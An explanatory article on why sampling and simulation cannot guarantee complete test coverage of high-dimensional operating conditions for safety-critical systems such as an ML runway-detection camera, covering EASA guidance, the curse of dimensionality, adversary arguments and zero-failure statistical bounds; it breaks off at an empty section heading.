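# Why sampling and simulation cannot guarantee complete coverage of high-dimensional operating conditions

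## Operating parameters, coverage and completeness

In the testing of safety-critical systems, coverage measures how much of the range of conditions a system must handle has been tested. Aircraft, cars and medical devices work under conditions that vary in many ways at once, and values that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. For example, a camera may cope with a low sun and with a wet runway, but fail when the low sun glares off the wet runway. Developers therefore test combinations, and because real flights and drives are slow and expensive, they do much of this testing in simulation, sometimes with millions of runs. Regulators need to know what they can conclude from these runs. This is especially important for systems built with machine learning, because their behaviour comes from training data, and engineers cannot simply read through their rules to see which combinations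 they treat differently.

### Parameters, cells and coverage

A hypothetical system finds the runway in a camera image during a landing approach. Its designers list the measurable conditions under which it runs: distance to the runway, height of the sun above the horizon, and rainfall. Each of these is an *operating parameter*. The *parameter space* is the set of all combinations of values that the parameters can take. A single point in it might be 2.4 km from the runway, with the sun 12 degrees above the horizon and 2.6 mm of rain an hour. The *dimension* of the space is the number of parameters that can vary independently. If distance and closing speed are both on the list, time to arrival does not add a dimension, because it can be calculated from them.

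The designers declare the part of that space in which the camera is meant to work, called the *operational design domain* (ODD). For example, the ODD might cover distances within 5 km of the runway, with the sun between 5 and 55 degrees above the horizon and rainfall below 10 mm an hour. The definition in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance on machine learning allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another, so the designers could allow heavier rain close to the runway than farther away.

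Distance and rainfall vary continuously, so even this small ODD holds infinitely many points. The usual remedy is to divide each range into intervals. One combination of intervals is a *cell* (also called a "bin" or "hypercube"), for example a distance of 2 to 2.5 km, sun at 10 to 15 degrees and 2 to 3 mm of rain. With ten intervals for each of the three parameters, the camera's ODD has 1,000 cells. *Coverage* is the share of cells, or of some other stated set of test targets, that the tests have exercised at least once. If the runs fall in 640 of the 1,000 cells, coverage is 64%, however many runs there were. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term this way, counting a cell as covered once it contains a single data point.

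*Representativeness* differs from coverage. Test cases are representative when they occur in the same proportions as the conditions met in use, and the probability distribution of those conditions is the *operational profile*. If 2% of real approaches take place in heavy rain, then about 2% of a representative test set does too. The two properties conflict because coverage gives a cell that comes up once in a million approaches the same weight as the most common cell, while a representative test set will contain few or no cases from it. A representative set is especially likely to miss combinations of rare conditions. EASA distinguishes an edge case, which is rare on one parameter, from a corner case, which is rare on at least two. If a certain sun height occurs in 1% of approaches and a certain rainfall in another 1%, and the two are independent, they occur together in one approach out of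 10,000. Adding a third independent condition that also occurs in 1% of approaches reduces this to one in a million.

A *completeness guarantee* is a justified claim that no part of the ODD has gone unchecked. Its strength depends on what counts as a part. A tester who has run the camera once in each of the 1,000 cells can guarantee that every cell has been checked, but not every point inside the cells. At any resolution, the guarantee covers only the listed parameters. EASA uses the term "novelty" for data that lie inside the ODD as described but would fall outside it if the description had included one more parameter. If nobody lists condensation on the lens as a parameter, testers can fill every cell without ever testing a fogged camera.

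### Three claims about a tested system

Reports of test results tend to blur three claims that need different evidence. The coverage claim is that the tests have exercised every cell at least once. The correctness claim is that the system behaves as it should throughout every cell. The rarity claim is that the *failure probability*, the chance that one run drawn from the operational profile ends in failure, is below a stated figure.

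The correctness claim is the one people usually want when they ask whether a dangerous combination remains, and it does not follow from the coverage claim. Suppose the camera loses the runway whenever the sun stands between 11.0 and 11.2 degrees and rain is falling. That is a *failure region*, a connected part of the parameter space in which the system behaves unsafely. A test with the sun at 12 degrees passes, the cell counts as covered, and the failure region sits untouched in the same cell. Stefani and colleagues are frank about this. They treat coverage as a record that a region was tested and call it "necessary but not sufficient for safety". (Even "necessary" holds only where the evidence consists of tests, since a proof can settle a cell without any run at all.)

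A test run can also execute faulty code without revealing the fault. Stefani and colleagues cite a model by the software engineer Jeffrey Voas, in which a test reveals a fault only if the run executes the faulty code, the fault then corrupts the program's internal state, and the corruption reaches an observable output. Covering a cell ensures only the first of these conditions. The test will still pass if a faulty formula gives the right number for the sun's height that day, or if a later step rounds the error away.

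Rarity does not imply correctness either. If the camera's failure region comes up once in ten million approaches, the rarity claim is true, and a failure probability of 10<sup>-7</sup> per approach may be good enough for many purposes. But a group of airlines that flies 20 million approaches a year will encounter the failure about twice a year. Even coverage and rarity together do not imply correctness, because in this example both can hold while the camera still fails under some combination of conditions.

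The inference works in the other direction. If the system behaves correctly at every point of the ODD and is used only inside it, the failure probability is zero. The standard way to show this correctness is *formal verification*, a mathematical proof, usually by computer, that a property holds for every input in a stated set. Size limits this approach. Stefani and colleagues note that formal methods are often difficult to apply to deep neural networks, which is why developers fall back on running the system and observing its behavior.

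### Choosing the test points

*Black-box sampling* means running a system at a set of points and observing only its outputs, without using its internal structure. The tester still has to decide which points to use.

The obvious choice is a grid, where the tester works through the cells in order and runs one point from each, usually the centre. This guarantees that every cell is covered, in as many runs as there are cells, but it is wasteful because it repeats the same few values of each parameter. A 1,000-run grid on three parameters tries only ten values of each, so if rainfall alone decides whether the camera fails, the 1,000 runs test only ten levels of rainfall. With twelve parameters, a grid that tries just two values of each needs 4,096 runs.

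Random sampling lets the tester fix the number of runs beforehand. A computer draws a value for each parameter, runs the system at the resulting point, and repeats. When it draws from the operational profile, the sample is representative apart from chance variation, and the share of failing runs estimates the failure probability. By chance, however, some cells receive several points and others none. Drawing from the operational profile also puts most runs in ordinary conditions, where failures may be rarest. *Rare-event simulation* is meant to address this by steering the sampling toward failures and then correcting the result so that it still estimates the true probability.

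Spread-out designs are a compromise between the two, and Latin hypercube sampling is the best known of them. For five runs on two parameters, the tester divides each range into five equally likely, numbered intervals. The tester then shuffles the numbers separately for each parameter, getting perhaps 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 for distance and 2, 5, 4, 1, 3 for sun height. The first run uses distance interval 3 and sun interval 2, the second uses distance interval 1 and sun interval 5, and so on. Within each interval, the tester picks a value at random. On a five-by-five grid of the intervals, each row and each column contains exactly one run.

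Such a design tests every interval of each parameter, which improves on plain random sampling, but it does not ensure that every combination of intervals is tested. The five runs occupy only five of the 25 cells. With twelve parameters, each cut into ten intervals, ten runs reach all 120 intervals but occupy only ten of a trillion cells. Plotting the tested values one parameter at a time would show no gaps. Stefani and colleagues raise a related objection to an earlier proposal by EASA and the company Collins Aerospace, which relied on Latin hypercube sampling. They argue that the method gives coverage in expectation, meaning on average over many repeated draws, whereas a guarantee would have to hold for the tests actually run.

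### How the cells multiply

The number of cells is the product of the numbers of intervals for each parameter, so *d* parameters with *k* intervals each give *k*<sup>*d*</sup> cells. The following figures are for an invented system with ten intervals per parameter and a simulator that completes 1,000 runs per second, with one run in each cell.

| Parameters | Cells | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
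| 3 | 1,000 | 1 second |
| 6 | 10<sup>6</sup> | 17 minutes |
| 9 | 10<sup>9</sup> | 12 days |
| 12 | 10<sup>12</sup> | 32 years |
| 15 | 10<sup>15</sup> | 32,000 years |
| 20 | 10<sup>20</sup> | 3 billion years |

Better placement of the points cannot shorten these times, because each run falls in only one cell and any method therefore needs at least as many runs as there are cells. Random sampling needs more, because some runs fall in cells already covered. A billion runs would cover at most 0.1% of the cells with twelve parameters, and at most one cell in a hundred billion with twenty.

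A simulator a thousand times as fast can cover only three more parameters in the same time. Halving every interval in the twelve-parameter example more than cancels that speedup, because it multiplies the cells by 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,096, and the original simulator would then need about 130,000 years instead of 32. The tester must therefore choose between wide cells, which need fewer runs but about which a single run reveals little, and narrow cells, which are too numerous to cover.

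Cells can be left out if their combinations of conditions are physically impossible or cannot lead to harm. In a case study of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, Stefani and colleagues removed about 60% of the cells for these reasons. Removing the same proportion would cut the twelve-parameter example from 32 years to about 13, but adding one parameter would then raise it to roughly 127. Restrictions that involve many parameters at once can remove far more than 60%, but each needs a justification from physics or the system's design, which the runs do not provide. Knowing that certain conditions tend to occur together helps less. Stefani and colleagues observe that this knowledge shows which combinations are unlikely but does not remove any of them, so a criterion that requires every cell regardless of likelihood still needs as many runs as before.

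### Where the question comes from

The mathematician Richard Bellman named the problem the "curse of dimensionality" while working on dynamic programming, a method that plans a sequence of decisions by reasoning backwards from the end. On a computer, the method typically fills in a table with one entry for every combination of the quantities that describe the situation, so each additional quantity multiplies the size of the table. The same arithmetic applies to safety, although Bellman was concerned only with calculation.

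In aviation, EASA's 2024 guidance suggests dividing the input space into hypercubes along the operating parameters and counting the data points in each as one way to judge whether a data set is complete. A developer who follows this suggestion literally with a dozen parameters faces the problem shown in the table above. The guidance is not binding, and formal rules are still pending. Comments on the agency's first proposal closed in March 2026, as Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

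Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center write that traditional sampling and brute-force simulation cannot provide the formal completeness guarantees that certification authorities require, because these methods either leave vast regions of a high-dimensional space unexplored or take an infeasible amount of computing. They make this general claim in their introduction, citing an earlier conference paper, and do not try to prove it.

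Complete coverage faces two separate obstacles. The first is the computing time needed to run every cell once. With three parameters this takes a second, and the method that Stefani and colleagues propose depends on this kind of enumeration, after first shrinking the space until there are few enough cells. The second is that a continuous range contains infinitely many values, so no amount of computing can check every point. To say anything about the points between those tested, a tester has to know something about how the system behaves there.

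## Mathematical results: why a finite set of samples leaves gaps

Suppose the runway camera has passed a million simulated approaches. Now imagine a faulty camera that behaves identically except inside one small box of conditions, where it loses the runway. A million test points leave gaps between them, and a small enough box can always fit inside one. The faulty camera would then have passed the same tests with the same outputs. A tester who knows only those outputs cannot tell which camera was tested, and so cannot rule out a failure.

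This is an *adversary argument*, in which an imagined opponent picks the system after seeing the list of tested points. It holds for any finite list, however long or well spread.

Choosing each new point based on the results so far, as in a search that homes in on weak spots, does not change this. Suppose the faulty camera's box lies away from every point the search visits when it tests the sound camera. On the faulty camera, the search starts at the same point and gets the same output, so it moves to the same next point. This repeats until the last run, and the search never enters the box. Novak and Sengelen Sevim (2026), in *Optimal Quadrature and the Curse of Dimensionality for a Veronese Class*, use this reasoning in a proof about numerical integration, the calculation of an average over a space from a limited number of values.

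Choosing the points at random helps a little, because the opponent cannot know them beforehand. But if one draw lands in the box with probability *p*, at least one of *N* draws does so with probability at most *Np*. All *N* draws therefore miss a box with *p* = 1/(1000*N*) at least 99.9% of the time, and the opponent can always make the box that small.

An engineer may have good reasons to think that no such faulty camera exists, but they come from optics or the camera's design, not from the million outputs. In *Approximation of Functions*, a survey of what one can learn about a function from a finite number of its values, Krieg and Ullrich (2026) express such prior knowledge as a *model class*, the set of all functions that knowledge allows. Testing rules out the functions that disagree with the results, and a guarantee has to hold for every function that remains. The practical question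 is how many tests a given piece of prior knowledge saves.

### Safety margins with a limited slope

Suppose the camera is allowed to misplace the runway by up to 10 metres, and at one tested point it is off by 6. Its *safety margin* there is 4 metres. Rescale every parameter to run from 0 to 1, and let the distance between two points be the largest difference in any single parameter. Suppose also that the margin changes by at most *L* = 40 metres per unit of distance, which is called a Lipschitz bound. Moving 0.1 away from the tested point reduces the margin by at most 4 metres, so the camera does not fail anywhere within that distance. In general, if a tested point has margin *m*, every point within a distance *m*/*L* of it is safe. With this bound, a single run can show that infinitely many points are safe, which no black-box result can do alone.

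The number of runs needed to settle the whole space follows from the volumes. The points within *m*/*L* of a tested point form a cube with sides of 2*m*/*L*, and with *d* parameters this cube has a volume of (2*m*/*L*)<sup>*d*</sup>. The whole space has a volume of 1. If no tested point has a margin above *m*, then *N* cubes can fill the space only if

*N* ≥ (*L*/2*m*)<sup>*d*</sup>.

A regular grid achieves this number when *L*/2*m* is a whole number. In the example, *L*/2*m* is 5, so three parameters need 125 runs, twelve need 244 million and twenty need 95 trillion. At 1,000 runs per second, twelve parameters would take less than three days and twenty would take about 3,000 years. Halving the margin *m* multiplies the number of runs by 2<sup>*d*</sup>. With a margin of 2 metres instead of 4, *L*/2*m* is 10, which gives the computing times in the previous section's table.

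With fewer runs, some point lies outside all the cubes, and a failure there is consistent with both the test results and the bound. One such system has a margin that falls from its measured value at each tested point as steeply as *L* allows and is below zero at the uncovered point.

Even the average of a function is hard to guarantee with this kind of knowledge. Krieg and Ullrich consider functions with *L* = 1 and show that any fixed method using *n* values can be wrong about the average by at least *n*<sup>−1/*d*</sup>/8. Guaranteeing an error below 1/80 therefore takes at least 10<sup>*d*</sup> values. Their proof uses a "fooling function", whose value at each point is the distance to the nearest tested point. This function and its negative are both zero at every tested point, so a method that uses only the tested values must give the same answer for both, although their averages differ.

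The factor of 1/8 matters because it stays fixed as parameters are added. *A gentle introduction to approximating high-dimensional integrals with lattice rules* (2026) points out that an error that shrinks as slowly as *n*<sup>−1/*d*</sup> does not by itself prove a curse of dimensionality, because the factor in front could shrink as *d* grows. *L* could shrink too. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions II* (2013) proves that, for spaces whose radius grows in proportion to √*d*, such as the unit cube, the curse disappears exactly when *L* falls faster than 1/√*d*. But the total change across the space then shrinks toward zero, so the exception covers only systems that hardly respond to their conditions.

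A tester cannot determine *L* from the tests. *L* is at least as large as the slope between any two tested points, but the margin may drop much more steeply somewhere between them. Some systems have no such bound. If software switches to a different mode when rainfall passes 5 mm an hour, the margin can jump at that value, so a test at 4.9 mm does not limit what the margin could be at 5.1 mm.

### The volume of a failure region

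Without a bound on the slope, finding a failure by random testing depends on the failure region being large enough for random runs to hit. In high dimensions, a region can be wide in every parameter and still occupy almost none of the space. A region that spans half of each range fills 1/2 of a one-parameter space, 1/4 of a two-parameter space and 2<sup>−*d*</sup> of a space with *d* parameters, which is about one millionth for twenty parameters. To fill even 1% of a twenty-parameter space, a region has to span 79% of every range.

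If a region fills a share *p* of the space, one uniformly random point misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* independent points all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, or roughly e<sup>−*Np*</sup>. After a million random runs on twenty parameters, there is still a 39% chance that none has touched a region spanning half of every range. A 95% chance of at least one hit takes about 3/*p* draws when *p* is small:

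| Parameters | Draws for a region spanning half of each range | Draws for a region spanning a tenth of each range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23 | 3,000 |
| 12 | 12,300 | 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| 20 | 3.1 million | 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> |

The figures in the table are for a failure that depends on all the parameters. If the failure depends on only three of the twenty, a region spanning a tenth of each of those three ranges fills a thousandth of the space, and about 3,000 draws would probably hit it.

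### Filling every cell by random draws

A tester who wants random runs to cover every cell faces what mathematicians call the coupon-collector problem, after people who collect picture cards from packets and keep getting duplicates. Suppose there are *M* equally likely cells. When *j* of them are still empty, a draw fills a new one with probability *j*/*M*, so the next success takes *M*/*j* draws on average. Adding these waiting times from *j* = *M* down to *j* = 1 gives

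*M* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*M*) ≈ *M* × (ln *M* + 0.58).

Putting at least one sample in each of a thousand cells takes about 7,500 random draws on average. Filling the last empty cell takes 1,000 of these, as many as a grid needs to cover every cell. For a 95% chance that no cell is empty, the tester needs about 9,900 draws. Twelve parameters with ten intervals each give a trillion cells, which take 28 trillion draws on average to fill, so the computing time rises from 32 years for the grid to about 890. If the tester stopped after a trillion draws, about 37% of the cells would still be empty.

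Covering every cell takes the fewest draws on average when all cells are equally likely. When the draws follow the operational profile, sampling just one cell that occurs once in a million approaches takes a million draws on average.

### Missed probability and missed distance

A similar problem arises when engineers use simulation to find which states a system can reach. They start from a set of possible states, such as the positions and speeds at which a vehicle might begin to brake. The states the system could be in some seconds later form the *reachable set*. If this set contains no dangerous state, the system is safe at that moment. Exact methods for computing the set work poorly with many state variables, so engineers often draw starting states at random, simulate each one and estimate the set from the endpoints.

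Such an estimate can be wrong in two ways. *Missed probability* is the chance that a new run ends outside the estimate. *Missed distance* is how far a reachable state can lie from the nearest state in the estimate. If a braking car stays in its lane from 99.99% of starting states but ends up 3 metres into the next lane from the rest, an estimate that leaves out the endpoints in the next lane has a missed probability of 0.01% and a missed distance of about 3 metres. A small missed probability supports the claim that runs ending outside the estimate are rare, and the number of samples needed to establish it need not grow with the dimension. An engineer needs to know the missed distance to show that no reachable state is dangerous.

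Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, worked out how many runs it takes to keep the missed distance below a chosen value. Their error measure, the Hausdorff distance, also counts the opposite mistake, in which the estimate extends beyond the true set. Their formulas use these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *N* | number of independent simulated runs |
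| *d* | number of state variables |
| *r* | largest acceptable distance error |
| δ | acceptable chance that the samples fail to achieve this |
| *R* | radius of a ball with the same volume as the set of starting states |
| *T* | length of simulated time |
| μ | limit on how fast runs separate: two runs that start a distance *s* apart are at most e<sup>μ*T*</sup>*s* apart at time *T* (μ is negative if runs converge) |
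| ρ | lowest sampling density, relative to uniform sampling (1 if sampling is uniform) |
| κ | smallest share of a small ball, centred on any starting state, that lies inside the starting set (1/4 for a square, because of its corners, and 2<sup>−*d*</sup> for a box) |

For fine accuracies, every reachable state lies within *r* of a sampled endpoint, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

*N* ≥ (1/ρκ) × (2e<sup>μ*T*</sup>*R*/*r*)<sup>*d*</sup> × [*d* ln(4e<sup>μ*T*</sup>*R*/*r*) + ln(1/κδ)].

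This upper bound comes from an argument similar to the coupon-collector argument. Liu and colleagues cover the reachable set with small balls, show that each ball has at least a certain probability of receiving an endpoint, and calculate how many draws will probably put at least one endpoint in every ball.

The lower bound concerns every possible way of turning endpoints into an estimate. If

*N* < (1/2ρκ) × (e<sup>μ*T*</sup>*R*/2*r*)<sup>*d*</sup> × ln(1/2δ),

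then for each method there is some system, among those with the same values of μ, ρ, κ and *R*, for which the error exceeds *r* with probability greater than δ. The proof is an adversary argument with probabilities. It uses two starting sets that share the same body, but one has a sharp tip only on the left and the other only on the right. As long as no sample falls in a tip, the two produce identical data, so any method gives the same estimate for both. The true reachable sets differ by more than 2*r*, which means that the estimate is off by more than *r* for at least one of them. A tip can be so small that hitting it takes a number of draws that grows exponentially with *d*.

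For example, take uniform sampling, runs that neither separate nor converge (μ = 0), κ = 2<sup>−*d*</sup>, an accuracy of *R*/20 and δ = 5%. With four state variables, the lower bound is about 184,000 runs and the upper bound about 950 million. With eight, they are about 30 billion and 7 × 10<sup>16</sup>. The bounds are too far apart to be much use for planning a test campaign, and the ratio between them grows more than fourfold with each variable. But even the lower bound grows twentyfold with each added variable.

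*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the work, had similar bounds but excluded starting sets with outward corners, such as boxes, and could not account for runs that converge. In a two-dimensional simulation in the newer paper, the number of samples needed for a fixed accuracy fell from about 30,000 to about 100 as the runs converged. When the starting set consisted of nine separate squares, however, the number stopped falling at 45, because the sampler still had to hit every square even after one sample was enough to cover each. The coupon-collector calculation gives 44 draws for a 95% chance of hitting all nine.

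### The robot-arm experiment

Liu and colleagues also measured how the error shrinks in a more realistic system, using simulated robot arms with two, three and four links. Each link adds a joint angle and a joint velocity, giving the arms four, six and eight state variables. A weak controller guided each arm along a set movement, from starting states that varied by up to 0.1 in each variable. The estimate was the smallest convex shape containing all the endpoints, and the error was the greatest distance from that shape to any of 2,000 separately simulated endpoints. They averaged the errors over 30 repetitions, with up to 3,000 runs in each.

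The error fell roughly as a power of the number of runs. On a plot with logarithmic axes, this relation is a straight line whose slope is the power. A slope of −0.333 means the error is proportional to *N*<sup>−0.333</sup>, so halving it takes 2<sup>1/0.333</sup>, or about 8, times as many runs. The table also gives results for a targeted method that uses half its runs on random starting states and then pushes each of these outward, toward more unusual endpoints. The last column gives the factor by which the number of runs must grow to halve an error that shrinks as *N*<sup>−1/*d*</sup>, the rate in the bounds.

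| State variables | Slope, random starts | Runs to halve the error | Slope, targeted starts | Runs to halve the error | Worst-case rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.333 | 8 times as many | −0.422 | 5 times | 16 times |
| 6 | −0.253 | 15 times | −0.287 | 11 times | 64 times |
| 8 | −0.216 | 25 times | −0.234 | 19 times | 256 times |

If these slopes held for larger samples, reducing the error to an eighth of its value at 3,000 runs would take about 1.5 million runs for the two-link arm and 45 million for the four-link arm. This deterioration is much milder than the worst case, but it comes from a single family of machines with at most eight variables, so it cannot be used to predict what would happen with twenty. At 3,000 runs, targeting the starting states reduced the error by 59% with four variables but by only 13% with eight.

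The lower bound applies only to methods that use just the endpoints of independent random runs. It does not cover adaptive methods, which use earlier results to choose later runs, or methods that use a model of the system's dynamics. It also describes the hardest system in a family, and a particular system may be much easier. The simple adversary argument does cover adaptive testers, but it assumes the opponent can choose any system. The proof by Liu and colleagues does not settle whether adaptive sampling could beat their bound on the better-behaved systems they consider.

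### Smoother systems

Defenders of sampling can reply that real systems are rarely this difficult. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (2010) argues more generally that functions from real problems often have more structure than the worst cases and are easier to reconstruct from samples. One possible structure is smoothness. A Lipschitz bound limits only the slope of the safety margin. If an engineer also knows that the slope changes gradually, each test gives information about points farther away.

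Knowing that a function is smooth reduces the number of tests needed. Krieg and Ullrich report that if all derivatives up to order *s* stay below 1, guaranteeing an estimate of the average to within ε takes about (*cd*/ε)<sup>*d*/*s*</sup> function values, where *d* is the number of parameters and *c* depends only on *s*. With twelve parameters, the exponent is 3 for *s* = 4, compared with 12 for *s* = 1. For any fixed *s*, however, the exponent still grows with *d*. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions* (2012) first proved that the number of values needed for these functions grows at least exponentially with *d*.

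*Sparse grids*, which the mathematician Sergey Smolyak introduced in 1963, exploit smoothness with fewer points. With ten parameters and five values each, a full grid has 9.8 million points. A standard sparse grid using the same five values has 221, and in each of them at least eight of the ten parameters are at the middle of their range. This works well when the joint effect of many parameters is smooth and gentle, and the error then shrinks at a rate that does not depend on *d*. But the factor multiplying that rate can still grow with *d*, and all 221 tests would miss a failure that requires three parameters to be away from the middle.

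Even unlimited smoothness does not remove the curse of dimensionality in general. Erich Novak and Henryk Woźniakowski studied functions of *d* parameters whose derivatives of every order stay below 1. They proved that with fewer than 2<sup>*d*/2</sup> values (for even *d*), no method can guarantee a smaller error at the worst point than guessing zero everywhere. In February 2026, Krieg and Ullrich still listed it as an open question whether the curse also applies to estimating the average of such a function. Novak and Sengelen Sevim report that Sengelen Sevim has since proved that it does, and that the number of values required grows by a factor of at least about 1.105 per parameter.

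These growth rates are modest, though. For twenty parameters, 2<sup>*d*/2</sup> is only 1,024, and a factor of 1.105 per parameter less than triples the number of samples for every ten parameters added. These are minimum requirements, and the true ones may be much higher, but meeting the minimums for a system with twenty parameters would be feasible. Krieg and Ullrich also describe a different class of infinitely smooth functions that avoids the curse of dimensionality, and they reject the general claim that smoothness does not help.

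For a function with values between −1 and 1, *n* independent random draws estimate the average with a typical error of at most 1/√*n*, whatever the dimension *d*. A failure probability is such an average, so estimating it is far easier than ruling out failure. Finding the error at the worst point requires knowing the function everywhere. According to Krieg and Ullrich, the curse of dimensionality remains for that problem even when the functions are infinitely smooth and the measurements are random and adaptive.

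### Systems that depend on few variables

The number of runs can fall much further if most of the parameters do not matter. Suppose a system has twenty parameters but its behaviour depends on only three. A tester who knows which three can cover them with 1,000 cells instead of 10<sup>20</sup>. If the tester knows only that there are three, running a separate grid for each of the 1,140 possible trios takes 1.14 million runs, or 19 minutes at 1,000 runs per second.

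Novak and Woźniakowski developed a general theory of when such savings are possible. They call a problem *tractable* if the number of values it requires grows no faster than some fixed power of *d* and of 1/ε. Krieg and Ullrich collect structures that make problems tractable. The function may be a sum of pieces that each involve only a few parameters, or the parameters may have decreasing importance, with weights whose total grows no faster than the logarithm of *d*. For one class of functions, the tester does not need to know which parameters are important, but the known algorithm has to work with at least 2<sup>*d*</sup> coefficients, so the computation may be impractical even though the number of samples is manageable.

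Many of these results limit the error averaged over the space, which is a weaker guarantee than a safety case needs. If a reconstruction is perfect except on a millionth of the space, where it is wrong by one unit, its root-mean-square error is only 0.001, yet a failure region could fit inside that millionth.

Samples cannot show that a system has such a structure. For example, suppose a camera depends on only three of twenty parameters. If it were altered only inside a small untested box that spans a limited range of all twenty, it would give the same results in every test but would now depend on all twenty. Engineers often decide which parameters they can ignore by using sensitivity analysis, which estimates from samples how much of the variation in a system's output each parameter accounts for. But if the output shifts by ten standard deviations inside a region that fills a millionth of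 the space, the shift adds only about 0.01% to the total variance. The samples may miss the region entirely, and even if one landed there, an analyst would normally dismiss so small an effect.

The evidence therefore has to come from inside the system or from physics. If a collision-warning program reads only the time to arrival, inspecting its code shows that distance and closing speed can affect it only through their ratio, which removes one dimension. Formal verification can sometimes establish similar facts for more complicated programs. The runway camera is harder because sun, rain and distance all change the same pixels, and a neural network can combine those pixels in ways its designers never specified.

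## Statistical results: what tests without a failure prove

Testers who cannot rule out every failure may still be able to show that failures are rare. The number of tests needed does not depend on the number of operating parameters, which is the strongest argument for sampling.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the runway camera fails with probability *p* on an approach drawn at random from the operational profile. By the same reasoning as for random points that all miss a failure region, *N* independent runs all pass with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The larger *p* is, the luckier a clean record would have to be. By convention, statisticians discard every value of *p* that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value solves

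(1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> = 0.05,

which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*N*</sup>, or about 3/*N*, because ln 0.05 is −2.996. After a million approaches without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the camera fails in fewer than three approaches per million. For 99% confidence the limit is 4.61/*N*. If one of the runs fails, the 95% limit rises to about 4.74/*N*.

This derivation does not depend on the dimension. A grid over twelve parameters with ten intervals each takes a trillion runs, but three million runs without a failure support a failure probability below one in a million whether the camera has twelve parameters or two hundred. The tester does not need to know how steeply the safety margin can fall or which parameters matter. However, the runs must follow the operational profile, so a sample spread evenly over the grid cells does not support this bound.

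The 95% describes the method. A tester who applies it to cameras that are worse than the limit will wrongly pass at most one in twenty of them on average. It is not the probability that this particular camera is good enough, which also depends on how good such cameras tend to be.

### What the bound leaves open

The bound limits the combined probability of all failure regions but does not show where they are. A million runs without a failure could come from a perfect camera, from a camera with a thousand failure regions that each come up once in a billion approaches, or from a camera with a single failure region that comes up once in a million. A million runs would miss that single region 37% of the time.

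The limit is also weaker for particular conditions. If 2% of approaches take place in heavy rain, about 20,000 of the million runs cover heavy rain, and the failure probability there is below 3/20,000, or 1.5 in 10,000. For a combination of conditions that occurs once in a million approaches, the tester can expect one run. The camera could fail every time in those conditions and still meet the overall limit.

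Whether a given failure probability is low enough depends on how often people use the system. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, calculated the chance that a system gets through its whole working life without a failure:

| System | Uses | *p* = 10<sup>−3</sup> | *p* = 10<sup>−7</sup> | *p* = 10<sup>−9</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection system of a nuclear plant, two demands a year for 30 years | 60 | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
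| Flight-critical system on 400 airliners, 300 flights a year each for 30 years | 3.6 million | about 0 | 70% | 99.6% |
| Critical system in a million cars, 300 trips a year each for 10 years | 3 billion | about 0 | about 0 | 5% |

Three thousand runs without a failure would be enough to support the 94% figure for the nuclear plant. For the airliner, even 30 million failure-free flights would leave up to a 30% chance of at least one failure.

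### Random points and the largest empty box

In the adversary argument, an opponent sees the tested points and then hides a failure in a gap between them. An *ε-net* is a set of points that hits every region with probability at least ε in a chosen family, such as all boxes. If the tested points form an ε-net for boxes, the opponent can hide a failure only in a box with probability below ε.

About 3/ε random draws have a 95% chance of hitting one particular box of probability ε. Hitting every such box takes more draws, because there are infinitely many boxes and some will be missed. But boxes with nearly the same edges overlap almost completely, so checking a finite list is enough. *Expected dispersion of uniformly distributed points* (Hinrichs, Krieg and colleagues, 2019) uses a list of at most (6e/δ)<sup>2*d*</sup> boxes, chosen so that every box in the unit cube lies between two listed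 ones whose volumes differ by at most δ. All *n* points miss a listed box of volume *s* with probability (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and adding these probabilities over the list limits the chance that any box is missed. The list grows exponentially with *d*, but (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup> shrinks exponentially with *n*, so *n* only has to grow in proportion to *d*.

They proved that for *n* uniformly random points, with *n* greater than *d*, the average volume of the largest empty box lies between *d*/(2e*n*) and (9*d*/*n*) ln(e*n*/*d*). The following table applies their results to twenty parameters. The second column gives the width of a box of that volume if it spans the same share of every parameter's range.

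| Volume of the largest empty box | Width in each range | Points that are certainly too few | Points that are certainly enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 370 | 200,000 |
| One in a million | 50% | 3.7 million | 4.3 billion |
| 10<sup>−20</sup> | 10% | 3.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

In the first row, at most 200,000 runs are needed to leave no empty box above 1% of the volume on average, which takes less than four minutes at 1,000 runs per second. In twenty dimensions, however, a box of that volume can span most of every range. Leaving no empty box that spans a tenth of every range would take at least about 12 billion years at the same speed.

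Placing the points carefully helps with large boxes. For a fixed ε, the number of points the best designs need grows only with the logarithm of *d*, so going from 20 parameters to 400 roughly doubles the known bounds. The number grows faster as ε shrinks. *Lower bounds on the minimal dispersion of point sets via cover-free families* (Trödler, Volec and Vybíral, 2025) reports that it grows roughly as 1/ε<sup>2</sup> as long as ε is above about 1/(4√*d*).

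Every design needs at least about 1/ε points, because if the space is cut into *n* + 1 slices of equal volume, at least one slice contains none of the *n* points.

These results also depend on the regions having a simple shape. If the opponent may choose any shape, it can choose the whole space except the tested points, a region that has probability 1 and contains no test. In a more realistic case, a camera might fail whenever the ratio of two parameters falls within a narrow band. The band runs diagonally through the space and contains only small boxes, so it can have a substantial probability even though every box inside it has probability below ε. If a failure region with probability *p* was fixed before the tester drew the points, 3/*p* draws are still likely to hit it, whatever its shape.

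### Conditions that have not come up yet

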